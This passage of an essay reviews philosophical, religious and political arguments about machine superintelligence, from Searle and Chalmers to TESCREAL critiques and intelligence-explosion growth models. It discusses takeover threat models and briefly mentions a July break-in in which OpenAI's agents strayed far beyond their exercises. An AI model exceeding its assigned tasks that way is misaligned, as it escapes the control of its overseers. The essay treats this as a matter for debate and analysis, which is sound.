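A complex system, in the sense used here, keeps evolving, never settles into balance, and behaves differently in different surroundings. A jet engine is complicated but not complex, and engineers have equations for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) bases its argument mainly on the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. When a process is ergodic, as with a fair roulette wheel, a long enough record of its past shows what its future will be like. A conversation is not ergodic, because the next remark may depend on a joke somebody made an hour ago, or may be one that nobody has ever made before. On this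 view, faster computers would not help, because we lack the mathematics to model such systems.

Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine with human-level intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, and they have no theorem that rules out human-level machine intelligence in the same way. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who has worked at the same university as Smith, presses this objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that they examine the existing kinds of mathematical model and find them all inadequate, which does not show that nobody will ever find another kind. They answer that finding one would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. That may be so, but the discovery of calculus shows that people do sometimes find powerful new kinds of mathematics.

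Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs such a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. People do not drive that reliably, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

The second premise conflates copying a system with predicting it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a computer can copy the mind only partially, as a forecast partially copies the weather. This comparison supports their opponents more than it supports them. No program can predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given afternoon next year, but a good one can produce a year of imaginary weather that would seem normal to people who live there. Likewise, a copy of a mathematician would have to do mathematics as well as the original, but it would not have to think the same thoughts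 at the same times.

### Symbols without meaning

In 1999 John Searle, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, reviewed one of Kurzweil's books for The New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that all of Kurzweil's predictions about the powers of computers would come true, and said that this had no bearing on whether computers would have minds.

His reason is a thought experiment from 1980, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book directs, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle concludes:

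1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Thoughts have meaning.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. So running a program is never enough to make a computer think.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still not understand a word of Chinese. People have argued about this ever since.

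Searle called the brain a biological machine, and he thought that people might build an artificial one from other materials, as they have built artificial hearts. An artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart cannot do. In the same way, he thought, an artificial brain would have to cause consciousness and not merely model the processes that cause it.

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and used the argument against the fear of a takeover. He told readers not to fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", as quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He reasoned that computers have no consciousness, and that without it they have no real motives and so cannot really be malicious.

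Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what machines do. Google took great care over the safety of its self-driving cars, although no one thought the cars were malicious. Chalmers had already answered Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by a system's outputs. He wrote that if machines produce superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

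On this point Searle's critics are clearly right. A machine without consciousness cannot hate us, but the paperclip machine is dangerous without hating anyone. Searle's comparison with digestion also fails. A simulated stomach is useless because people need the physical product, but they need only a plan from a strategist, and a plan works just as well if whatever produced it understood nothing. A simulated banker that sends instructions to a real bank moves real money, even though a simulated storm leaves the streets dry. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) imagines a machine that argues with people about whether it is intelligent, and asks who would then care what they call it.

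Floridi was just as unhappy with the review. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". But they outperform us at more and more tasks, he wrote, because people have adapted the world to suit them. A robot that could not cope with an ordinary kitchen can work well in a warehouse with a marked floor and a barcode on every shelf. Such machines can replace us without understanding anything. If so, Searle's argument does not give people whose jobs or government depend on these machines a reason to worry less.

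In essays published in 2015 and 2016, Floridi made fun of both people who expect superintelligence, whom he called "singularitarians", and people who think they can prove it impossible, whom he called "AItheists". He thought superintelligence was conceivable but utterly implausible, partly because we hardly understand how our own brains produce intelligence and so have no idea how to start engineering it. That reason looks weaker now, because engineers built today's language models without understanding how brains produce intelligence, and the models still learned to do many intelligent things.

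### Two reasons to think it possible

Refuting an argument that human-level AI is impossible does not show that it is possible. Chalmers offers two arguments that it is. He defines human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and he claims only that people will build one within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to go ahead prevents them.

Chalmers's first argument is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, and that people will be able to emulate it. Emulation means simulating the brain's inner workings closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behaviour. Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, he counts an emulation that behaves as a person does as human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that people will be able to emulate it. Chalmers thinks a computer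 can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, while they think mathematics cannot model the brain closely enough. If he is right about physics, anyone who rejects the argument has to hold that the mind affects behaviour in some way that physics leaves out.

Chalmers's second argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. We cannot tell from its success on Earth, because there is nobody to notice on planets where it failed. Octopuses became clever separately from our ancestors, which somewhat weakens this objection. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. He also observed that only three of the seven commentators who rejected the singularity outright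 had engaged with his arguments in detail.

In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. Engineers have since taken a route he mentioned only in passing, which is to give a machine a way of learning and a great deal to learn from. They have not emulated a human brain or evolved an artificial one.

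### The record of 2026

The arguments of Dreyfus and of Landgrebe and Smith imply that there are things computers will never do, so a computer that did one of those things would be evidence against them. Searle's argument implies only that computers will never understand what they do. Lucas's argument does imply that computers will always lack a certain ability, but few people would care that they lacked it.

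Landgrebe and Smith published their book in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has a section on why conversation machines are doomed to fail, and in an endorsement in its opening pages a philosopher writes that every dialogue is different and that the old patterns never work. Landgrebe and Smith had also argued, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that no source could provide adequate training material for language. Large samples of human writing turned out to be adequate for training models to converse on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) nevertheless kept the core argument in a second edition.

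Mathematics provides even stronger evidence against the first premise, that only a copy of the brain could match us. In September 2026, AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The book uses turbulence in fluids as an example of a complex system that has defeated mathematicians. The proof does not make turbulence any easier to predict, so it does not affect the third premise. But it shows that agents that are not copies of a brain can do original work on some of the hardest equations in physics.

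In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. An old question about multiplying two large square tables of numbers was also answered exactly that month. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to end up at 2. Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the exponent is 2.25. A machine that only recombined what people had written would have been more likely to support the answer researchers expected.

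None of this would have troubled Lucas, who said that machines produce the theorems of a formal system. Many of these proofs have versions that a computer has checked line by line, so they are theorems of that kind. Floridi could add that mathematics suits machines about as well as any subject can, since no proof depends on finding an object in a physical space.

AI's record is uneven even in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the unreleased model behind OpenAI's manuscripts of October 6 was given about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt, and solved or made progress on 372. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error.

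The best evidence of unevenness comes from much easier questions. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when an answer counted only if the model got it right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

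Dreyfus would have recognised this pattern. Machines are weakest at physical work and at seeing what is in front of them, which people do without reasoning. But he expected machines to meet a limit they could not pass, and 96% is too high to be evidence of one. His argument now only explains why a machine can settle a famous conjecture and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. Such lapses would matter if a machine had to carry out a long plan without help, though less if it could check its own work or have other machines check it.

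According to Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Dreyfus also thought that AI could have values only if it grew up and learned them as we do. He meant this as a limit on what AI could achieve, but machines can now solve hard problems without anything like a childhood. If he was right about values, they may have become capable without acquiring ours, which is what people who fear a takeover worry about.

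Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that nobody can predict a complex system in detail. If so, nobody could make an exact working copy of a particular person. Nor could anybody work out in advance what will happen when millions of AI agents deal with one another and with us, because the agents and people together surely form a complex system, whether or not a single computer is one. That unpredictability does not support the subtitle of their book, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

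Nothing machines did in 2026 affects Searle's argument, because he had already granted that they could do such things. Chalmers disagrees with him about consciousness, and thinks that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner features of a mind. No test of behaviour can decide between them, because anyone can program a computer to print "I am conscious". The question matters most for the hope of living on as software, which Kurzweil expects people to do by scanning their brains. Searle thought they should first ask whether the new hardware would be conscious. If it were not, the person would be dead, though the software would still report that the move had succeeded.

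## The singularity read as a religious or political story

Scholars of religion and political critics both treat the singularity as a story and study what it does for the people who tell it. Scholars of religion ask why people such as Kurzweil came to hope for a life as software, and political critics ask who profits when others believe in the singularity.

### Four features of an apocalypse

Ancient Jews and Christians wrote apocalypses, books such as 4 Ezra and Revelation in which God is about to defeat the powers that make good people suffer. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci finds the same structure, without God, in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. He calls their outlook Apocalyptic AI.

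Ancient writers divided the world into a corrupt present age and a pure one to come. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into body and mind, or hardware and software, and value only the mind. Kurzweil looks forward to a time when the "dumb" matter of the universe turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

People feel alienated in the world as it is. Moravec's complaint is that we learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. (Most mourners would probably name something else.)

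Revelation, Moravec and Kurzweil all predict a new world that is coming soon and that nobody can stop. In Revelation God brings it about, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect it to come through evolution and faster computers. Moravec pictures robots spreading through space in a "Mind Fire" and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that the order of events also matches. In Revelation Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends, and in Moravec's account humans enjoy a paradise on earth before biological life gives way.

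Finally, believers expect new bodies. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable. Kurzweil thinks that we "don't always need real bodies", because a virtual body is enough in a virtual environment. He and Moravec also expect to bring back the dead as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people.

This description of the books is convincing, and Kurzweil hardly disputes it. He has called the work a spiritual quest. Fisher and Severini recount that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same promises among the futurists' present-day successors, who say that the world is broken and the body is bound to die, and that technology will fix both.

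Geraci's claim about causes, that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic tradition that pervades Western culture, is weaker. Chinese emperors outside that tradition swallowed mercury in the hope of living for ever, and the wish not to die hardly needs a special explanation. The parallel is also incomplete, because Moravec describes no last judgement, and presumably people would be uploaded regardless of how they had lived.

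His best evidence that religion makes a difference is Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in man-made things as well as natural ones. When factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he has also said that no one can be sure they will ever be conscious. None of this involves escaping from the body. But Japan differs from America in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of religion.

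Geraci also argues that Apocalyptic AI influences policy. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits "Kurzweil and others" with doubling spending on that research, though the others may have been mainly responsible. Of the robot enthusiasts who answered his survey, 30% had read at least one of the books. But at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec used to work, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before. Singularity University is a clearer example of somebody benefiting from these ideas. Google helped to fund it, Kurzweil's books served as textbooks, and more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on its first graduate programme.

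In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, Geraci says that an apocalypse, unlike a catastrophe, promises a better world after this one. By that definition, most Hollywood films that people call apocalyptic do not qualify, and neither does Yudkowsky's forecast that everyone will die. The four features therefore fit hopeful believers much better than frightened ones.

### Hope and dread among believers

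The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both the hopes and the fears about AI. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argued that anxiety lies at the root of both when she presented her findings at a conference on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, England, in April 2018. They add that the money for the centre that held the conference came from the Panacea Society, a religious group that had believed the land was the site of the Garden of Eden and that lost its last member in 2012.

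To study the hope, Singler attended a two-day meeting of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The roughly 60 participants were mostly young white men. One speaker told them that they had an urgent duty to phase out suffering, and that technology might make people happier from birth. The discussion turned to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. The speaker answered that low moods are associated with defeat and that happier citizens would be more active. When Singler suggested that the group's search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk of a deity, its members strongly denied it.

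She found the dread on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey, about 84% of the members who answered a question about religion held no religious views. In 2010, a member called Roko had posted an argument that goes roughly like this. A benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could do so much good. It might therefore punish everyone who knew it was possible but didn't help build it, since fear of the punishment would make people help. It could punish even the dead, by running simulations of them. Anyone who read the argument would then be at risk, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that was deadly to look at.

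Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage and banned the subject, which helped to make it famous. Some members said they had heard it all before in Sunday school. Others recognised Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the stakes are infinite. The reasoning has an obvious hole, because once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did before. (Roko relied on an unusual theory of rational choice to get round this.)

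The Basilisk does resemble hell, and it is interesting that atheists reinvented the idea. But anxiety explains less than it seems to, because people can also be anxious about real dangers, as those who raise money for cancer research are when they worry about the present and hope for a better future. The conference and the forum are only two examples, though Singler has observed similar groups elsewhere. Most people who worry about AI have never feared the Basilisk.

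Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project because machines as intelligent as humans always seem to be in the future. The comparison now looks strained. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844, and he did not. AI researchers have also missed many of their predicted dates, but they have since produced much of what they promised, including proofs that a computer can check.

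### Who is said to gain

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist and philosopher, thinks technology companies benefit from the idea of the singularity. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he compares the idea with Gnosticism, a family of ancient teachings that the material world is a botched creation and that knowledge sets the spirit free. He thinks a myth has taken on the outward form of a science, much as one mineral can replace another inside a crystal and keep the crystal's shape. Le blog de Benari's *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution* (2017) endorses the religious parallel and objects that five or six mass extinctions in the fossil record interrupt any smooth curve of progress.

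Ganascia calls companies that build AI while warning against it pyromaniac firemen. He argues that the warnings make them look responsible and distract from how they are taking over tasks that used to belong to states. He discussed the subject again in Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), and the interviewer came away more wary of cunning people than of machines.

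His evidence is mostly the companies' public conduct, but someone who sincerely feared AI and thought others would build it anyway might also build it and issue warnings. The charge also doesn't fit Bostrom, who had no AI company.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broader accusation that seven movements explain why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They call these movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want our descendants to settle space and take many new forms. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists try to give proper weight to the distant future. In Truthdig's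 *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres connects the same movements with the warnings of human extinction.

Their evidence is largely the movements' shared history and membership. Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and many of the same people and donors turn up in several of the movements. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, they trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century and say that the old prejudices persist. They think talk of safety and of benefiting humanity lets the builders of AGI gather power and escape accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, mocks company heads who promise utopia any day now, for a price that it says Altman put at seven trillion dollars.

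A movement's ancestry is weak evidence against it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statistics the idea of correlation, which is still sound mathematics. The writings of a movement's living members are better evidence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among threats to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to overtake the problem.

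Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the bundle contains something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence can spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would notice the same sort of likeness between Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. (Globaia's summary of the paper allows for this, so the complaint applies more to Torres's articles.)

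Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever they thought about the far future. That seems right, since Hubinger's estimate would alarm even a parent who had never considered the far future.

Syed Mustafa Ali thinks Geraci's religious reading leaves out race. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, he interprets talk of existential risk as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance while others contest it. It is hard to see what evidence would count against this interpretation.

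In *Digital Humanism*, first published in German in 2018, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the literary scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld offer an alternative to what they describe as a Silicon Valley ideology that starts from humane aims and ends by promising redemption through technology. They argue partly from philosophy and partly from films such as *The Matrix*. They maintain that people act for reasons and are responsible for what they do, while software only simulates this. In their view, treating machines as persons risks making us see people as machines too. They think technology companies benefit from the ideology, because their products look like steps towards salvation and nobody has to answer for what the software decides. The argument about simulation has the same limit as Searle's, since a machine without reasons of its own can still change the world, but the point about responsibility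 still holds because somebody chose to install the machine.

### How forecasts come to look like fate

Fisher and Severini study what influential people have written to find out how a guess about the future turns into something that everyone has to plan around, but they don't accuse anyone of lying.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than the curves of Vinge and Kurzweil, and concluded that machines would probably reach human level by the middle of the century. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the people behind the surveys had organised, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. People who dismiss the subject rarely attend such conferences or answer such surveys, so the results may reflect what enthusiasts already believed.

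Others leave out the uncertainty. In 2021 Altman described the future as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) as if technology had a course of its own, which makes it easy to forget that particular people are building it. Politicians can add to this impression of certainty. In June 2023, less than two weeks after many prominent researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the statement as a warning from "scientists and experts", although experts were deeply divided.

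Believing that AGI is inevitable changes what people do. A company that expects a rival to build AGI anyway has a strong reason to get there first, as Vinge saw in 1993. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A bank run works the same way, because depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Investors' belief could not make perpetual motion machines work, but a race to build something possible will usually bring it sooner. Talk of inevitability also benefits whoever is ahead, because it makes asking permission to build AGI seem pointless.

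Their doubts about the surveys have held up less well. If enthusiasts had skewed the results, the forecasts should have been too early, but after AI's mathematical results this year, the middle of the century looks too late, at least for intellectual work. Sceptics can also put too much faith in a favourite curve. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers S-curves, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72%. It has since passed 90% in the United States.

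### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, applies religious ideas to the opponents of technology rather than to its enthusiasts. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. The Washington Post obtained recordings and reported in October that Thiel thought the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in earlier centuries but would now be a Luddite who wants to stop science. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as people of that type.

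He had explained his reasoning that June in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He argued that frightened people will accept a world government if it promises to save them from nuclear war, climate change or AI, so the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering peace and safety. In this version of the story, the religious danger comes from the people who would restrain AI.

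Thiel knows the other side well. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Fisher and Severini list him among those who endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He has also invested in AI, and Douthat asked him whether the Antichrist might be pleased with what Palantir had built.

Without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument is a familiar one about power. A treaty against superintelligence, of the kind Miotti wants, would need inspectors in data centres and somebody willing to use force against cheats, and people who acquire such powers may not give them up. Brennan makes a similar point against Torres, who also supports a moratorium on AI research but does not explain how anyone would enforce it without the threat of military action. Thiel is right to worry about this, but whether it is worse than the danger from AI depends on how large that danger is, which we cannot estimate from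 scripture.

### What a belief's origin can show

Nearly everyone in the dispute has now called someone else a believer. Geraci applies the description to optimists, Torres to both optimists and pessimists, and Thiel to pessimists. Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and opportunists who want regulation to shut out their competitors. Floridi jokingly divides the debate into two rival churches, the singularitarians and the AItheists. Such descriptions can't be enough to refute a view, because they would then refute nearly every view about AI.

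Wishful thinking can be a reason to discount what someone predicts. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a singularity is near. A wishful forecaster would announce it nine times in ten if it were near and eight times in ten if it were not, so the announcement should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If another forecaster would also announce it nine times in ten if it were near, but only once in ten if it were not, their announcement should raise your estimate to 50%. Neither announcement should lower your estimate, because wishful thinking about a thing is not evidence against it.

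Kurzweil seems to have a personal stake in his forecast. He will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, and he has co-written a book about living long enough to live for ever. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which suggests that self-interest didn't drive it, although people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief. A forecaster's motives are a reason to discount only the claims we take on trust. Anyone can examine Good's argument about machines that design machines, and Kurzweil's liking for the conclusion doesn't weaken it.

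Knowing the shape of a story also helps in looking for what it leaves out. A story in which AI brings either heaven or hell leaves out machines that are very useful and moderately harmful. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that implicit religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to rank AI too high among the threats to humanity, compared with climate change. This suggestion is worth checking against Ord's reasons, but it is not a substitute for assessing them.

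Gebru and Torres propose a more practical alternative, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises as building "well-scoped" systems, each with a definite purpose. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays on X-rays whose diagnosis they know, but nobody can list everything that a general system ought to do. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics. The July break-in supports it, since OpenAI's agents strayed far from their exercises. However, a society that built only narrow systems would give up much of what makes general ones valuable.

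Fisher and Severini want many more philosophers and political theorists to join engineers in these debates, and they partly blame universities for leaving such questions to the technology industry. An engineer who trains models probably knows more than any philosopher about what next year's models will do. But if Hubinger's figure is right, somebody also has to decide whether a company may take a 10% risk with everyone's lives, and technical knowledge doesn't entitle engineers to a greater say in that decision.

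## Would machine intelligence grow explosively?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers set out the argument in a way that shows which step he thought was open to question.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a human-level machine and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he takes to be as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is this:

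1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise carries his usual proviso that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way.

Philosophers who think computers can never match people reject the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't such a method because, as he points out, better sex would not produce more intelligent children. Engineers can extend a learning program by improving the way it learns or giving it more to learn from. They have improved language models in both ways, so the second premise looks safe.

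The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers is also at least 10% better at designing machines. It can then build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since at 10% a generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

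Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It works for any ability where having more of it makes a system better at building systems with even more of it, and programming is a plausible example. But people would care about an explosion in programming ability only if other abilities rose with it. He thinks the ability to do science is more likely to do so than the ability to be happy.

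He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. He answers that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

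Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will be a decision not to go ahead. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might stop the research. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then probably get there first. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

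### Three kinds of growth

How far machine intelligence would grow depends heavily on whether returns diminish. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is about 13,800 times as intelligent as the original machine. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never passes about 2.7 times its starting level, however many generations follow. If each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, it never passes 1.22 times that level.

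These futures look much alike at first. After five generations, intelligence has reached 1.61 times its starting level if the percentage gain stays steady, and 1.48 times if each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before. Engineers with an imperfect measure of intelligence might not be able to tell which path they were on.

Generations also take time, and a more general law takes this into account. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose that

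dI/dt = a·I^(1+k)

where a is a positive constant that sets the pace. Dividing by I gives the percentage rate of growth, a·I^k, so k measures how that rate responds as machines improve.

- If k is below 0, the percentage rate falls as machines improve. Growth never stops, but it is slower than exponential. At k = −1, intelligence rises by the same amount every year.
- If k is 0, the percentage rate stays the same and growth is exponential.
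- If k is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. At k = 1 the doubling time halves at every step, as in Yudkowsky's early calculation of a singularity in 2021.

Mathematicians call growth of the last kind hyperbolic. Its equation gives a date when the growing quantity becomes infinite. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the growth by then.

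Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known model of this kind:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom supposes that when machines do the designing, optimization power grows in proportion to their intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, their intelligence grows exponentially. He then supposes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, which makes the growth hyperbolic with k = 1.

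Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the results. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and is infinite at 18. (The numbers come out this way if human designers carry on with a constant effort that equals the machine's at the start.)

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted almost the same law to a real population, using 24 estimates of the number of people in the world from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding makes life harder and slows growth. But people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and therefore grow at a faster percentage rate.

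The equation that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. In the notation above, k is about 1. The equation typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it put an infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They assured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because "They will be squeezed to death."

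The joke came with a serious recommendation to cut the average family to just over two children. For a while the equation was fairly accurate. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population began to fall below the equation's curve around 1993. For the start of 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion, but fewer than 8 billion people were alive. The predicted Friday came last month, when the population was a little over 8 billion.

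The equation failed because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly as the paper recommended and mostly without coercion. Growth slowed long before people ran out of food or room. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports.

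Even the long fit was less impressive than it looked. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, went back over the record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth had become hyperbolic only around 1700, and that the population has been leaving the curve in this century. (He expects the peak around 2030, half a century before the UN does.)

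So a growth curve can fit past data closely and have a sensible explanation, yet still fail to predict what happens next. Von Foerster could not have known from the population totals of 1960 that parents would soon choose to have fewer children. But this cause has no obvious counterpart in machines, because a company that can copy a useful program has no reason to want fewer copies.

Growth can matter without becoming infinite. Thorstad says that the period of sharp acceleration will end with a relatively modest effect on total population, but the number of people has risen more than fivefold since 1900, with substantial effects on forests and fisheries.

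### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad uses the population curve as a warning. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He thinks philosophers have offered far too little evidence for that claim, and he raises five objections to it.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while something that doubles every two years takes 20. Defenders of an explosion usually expect even faster growth, continuing until machines are at least several thousand times as intelligent as people. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that showing it is possible is not enough.

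He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the least wary ones near the surface are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept improving at the pace known as Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies made up the difference with more people and money.

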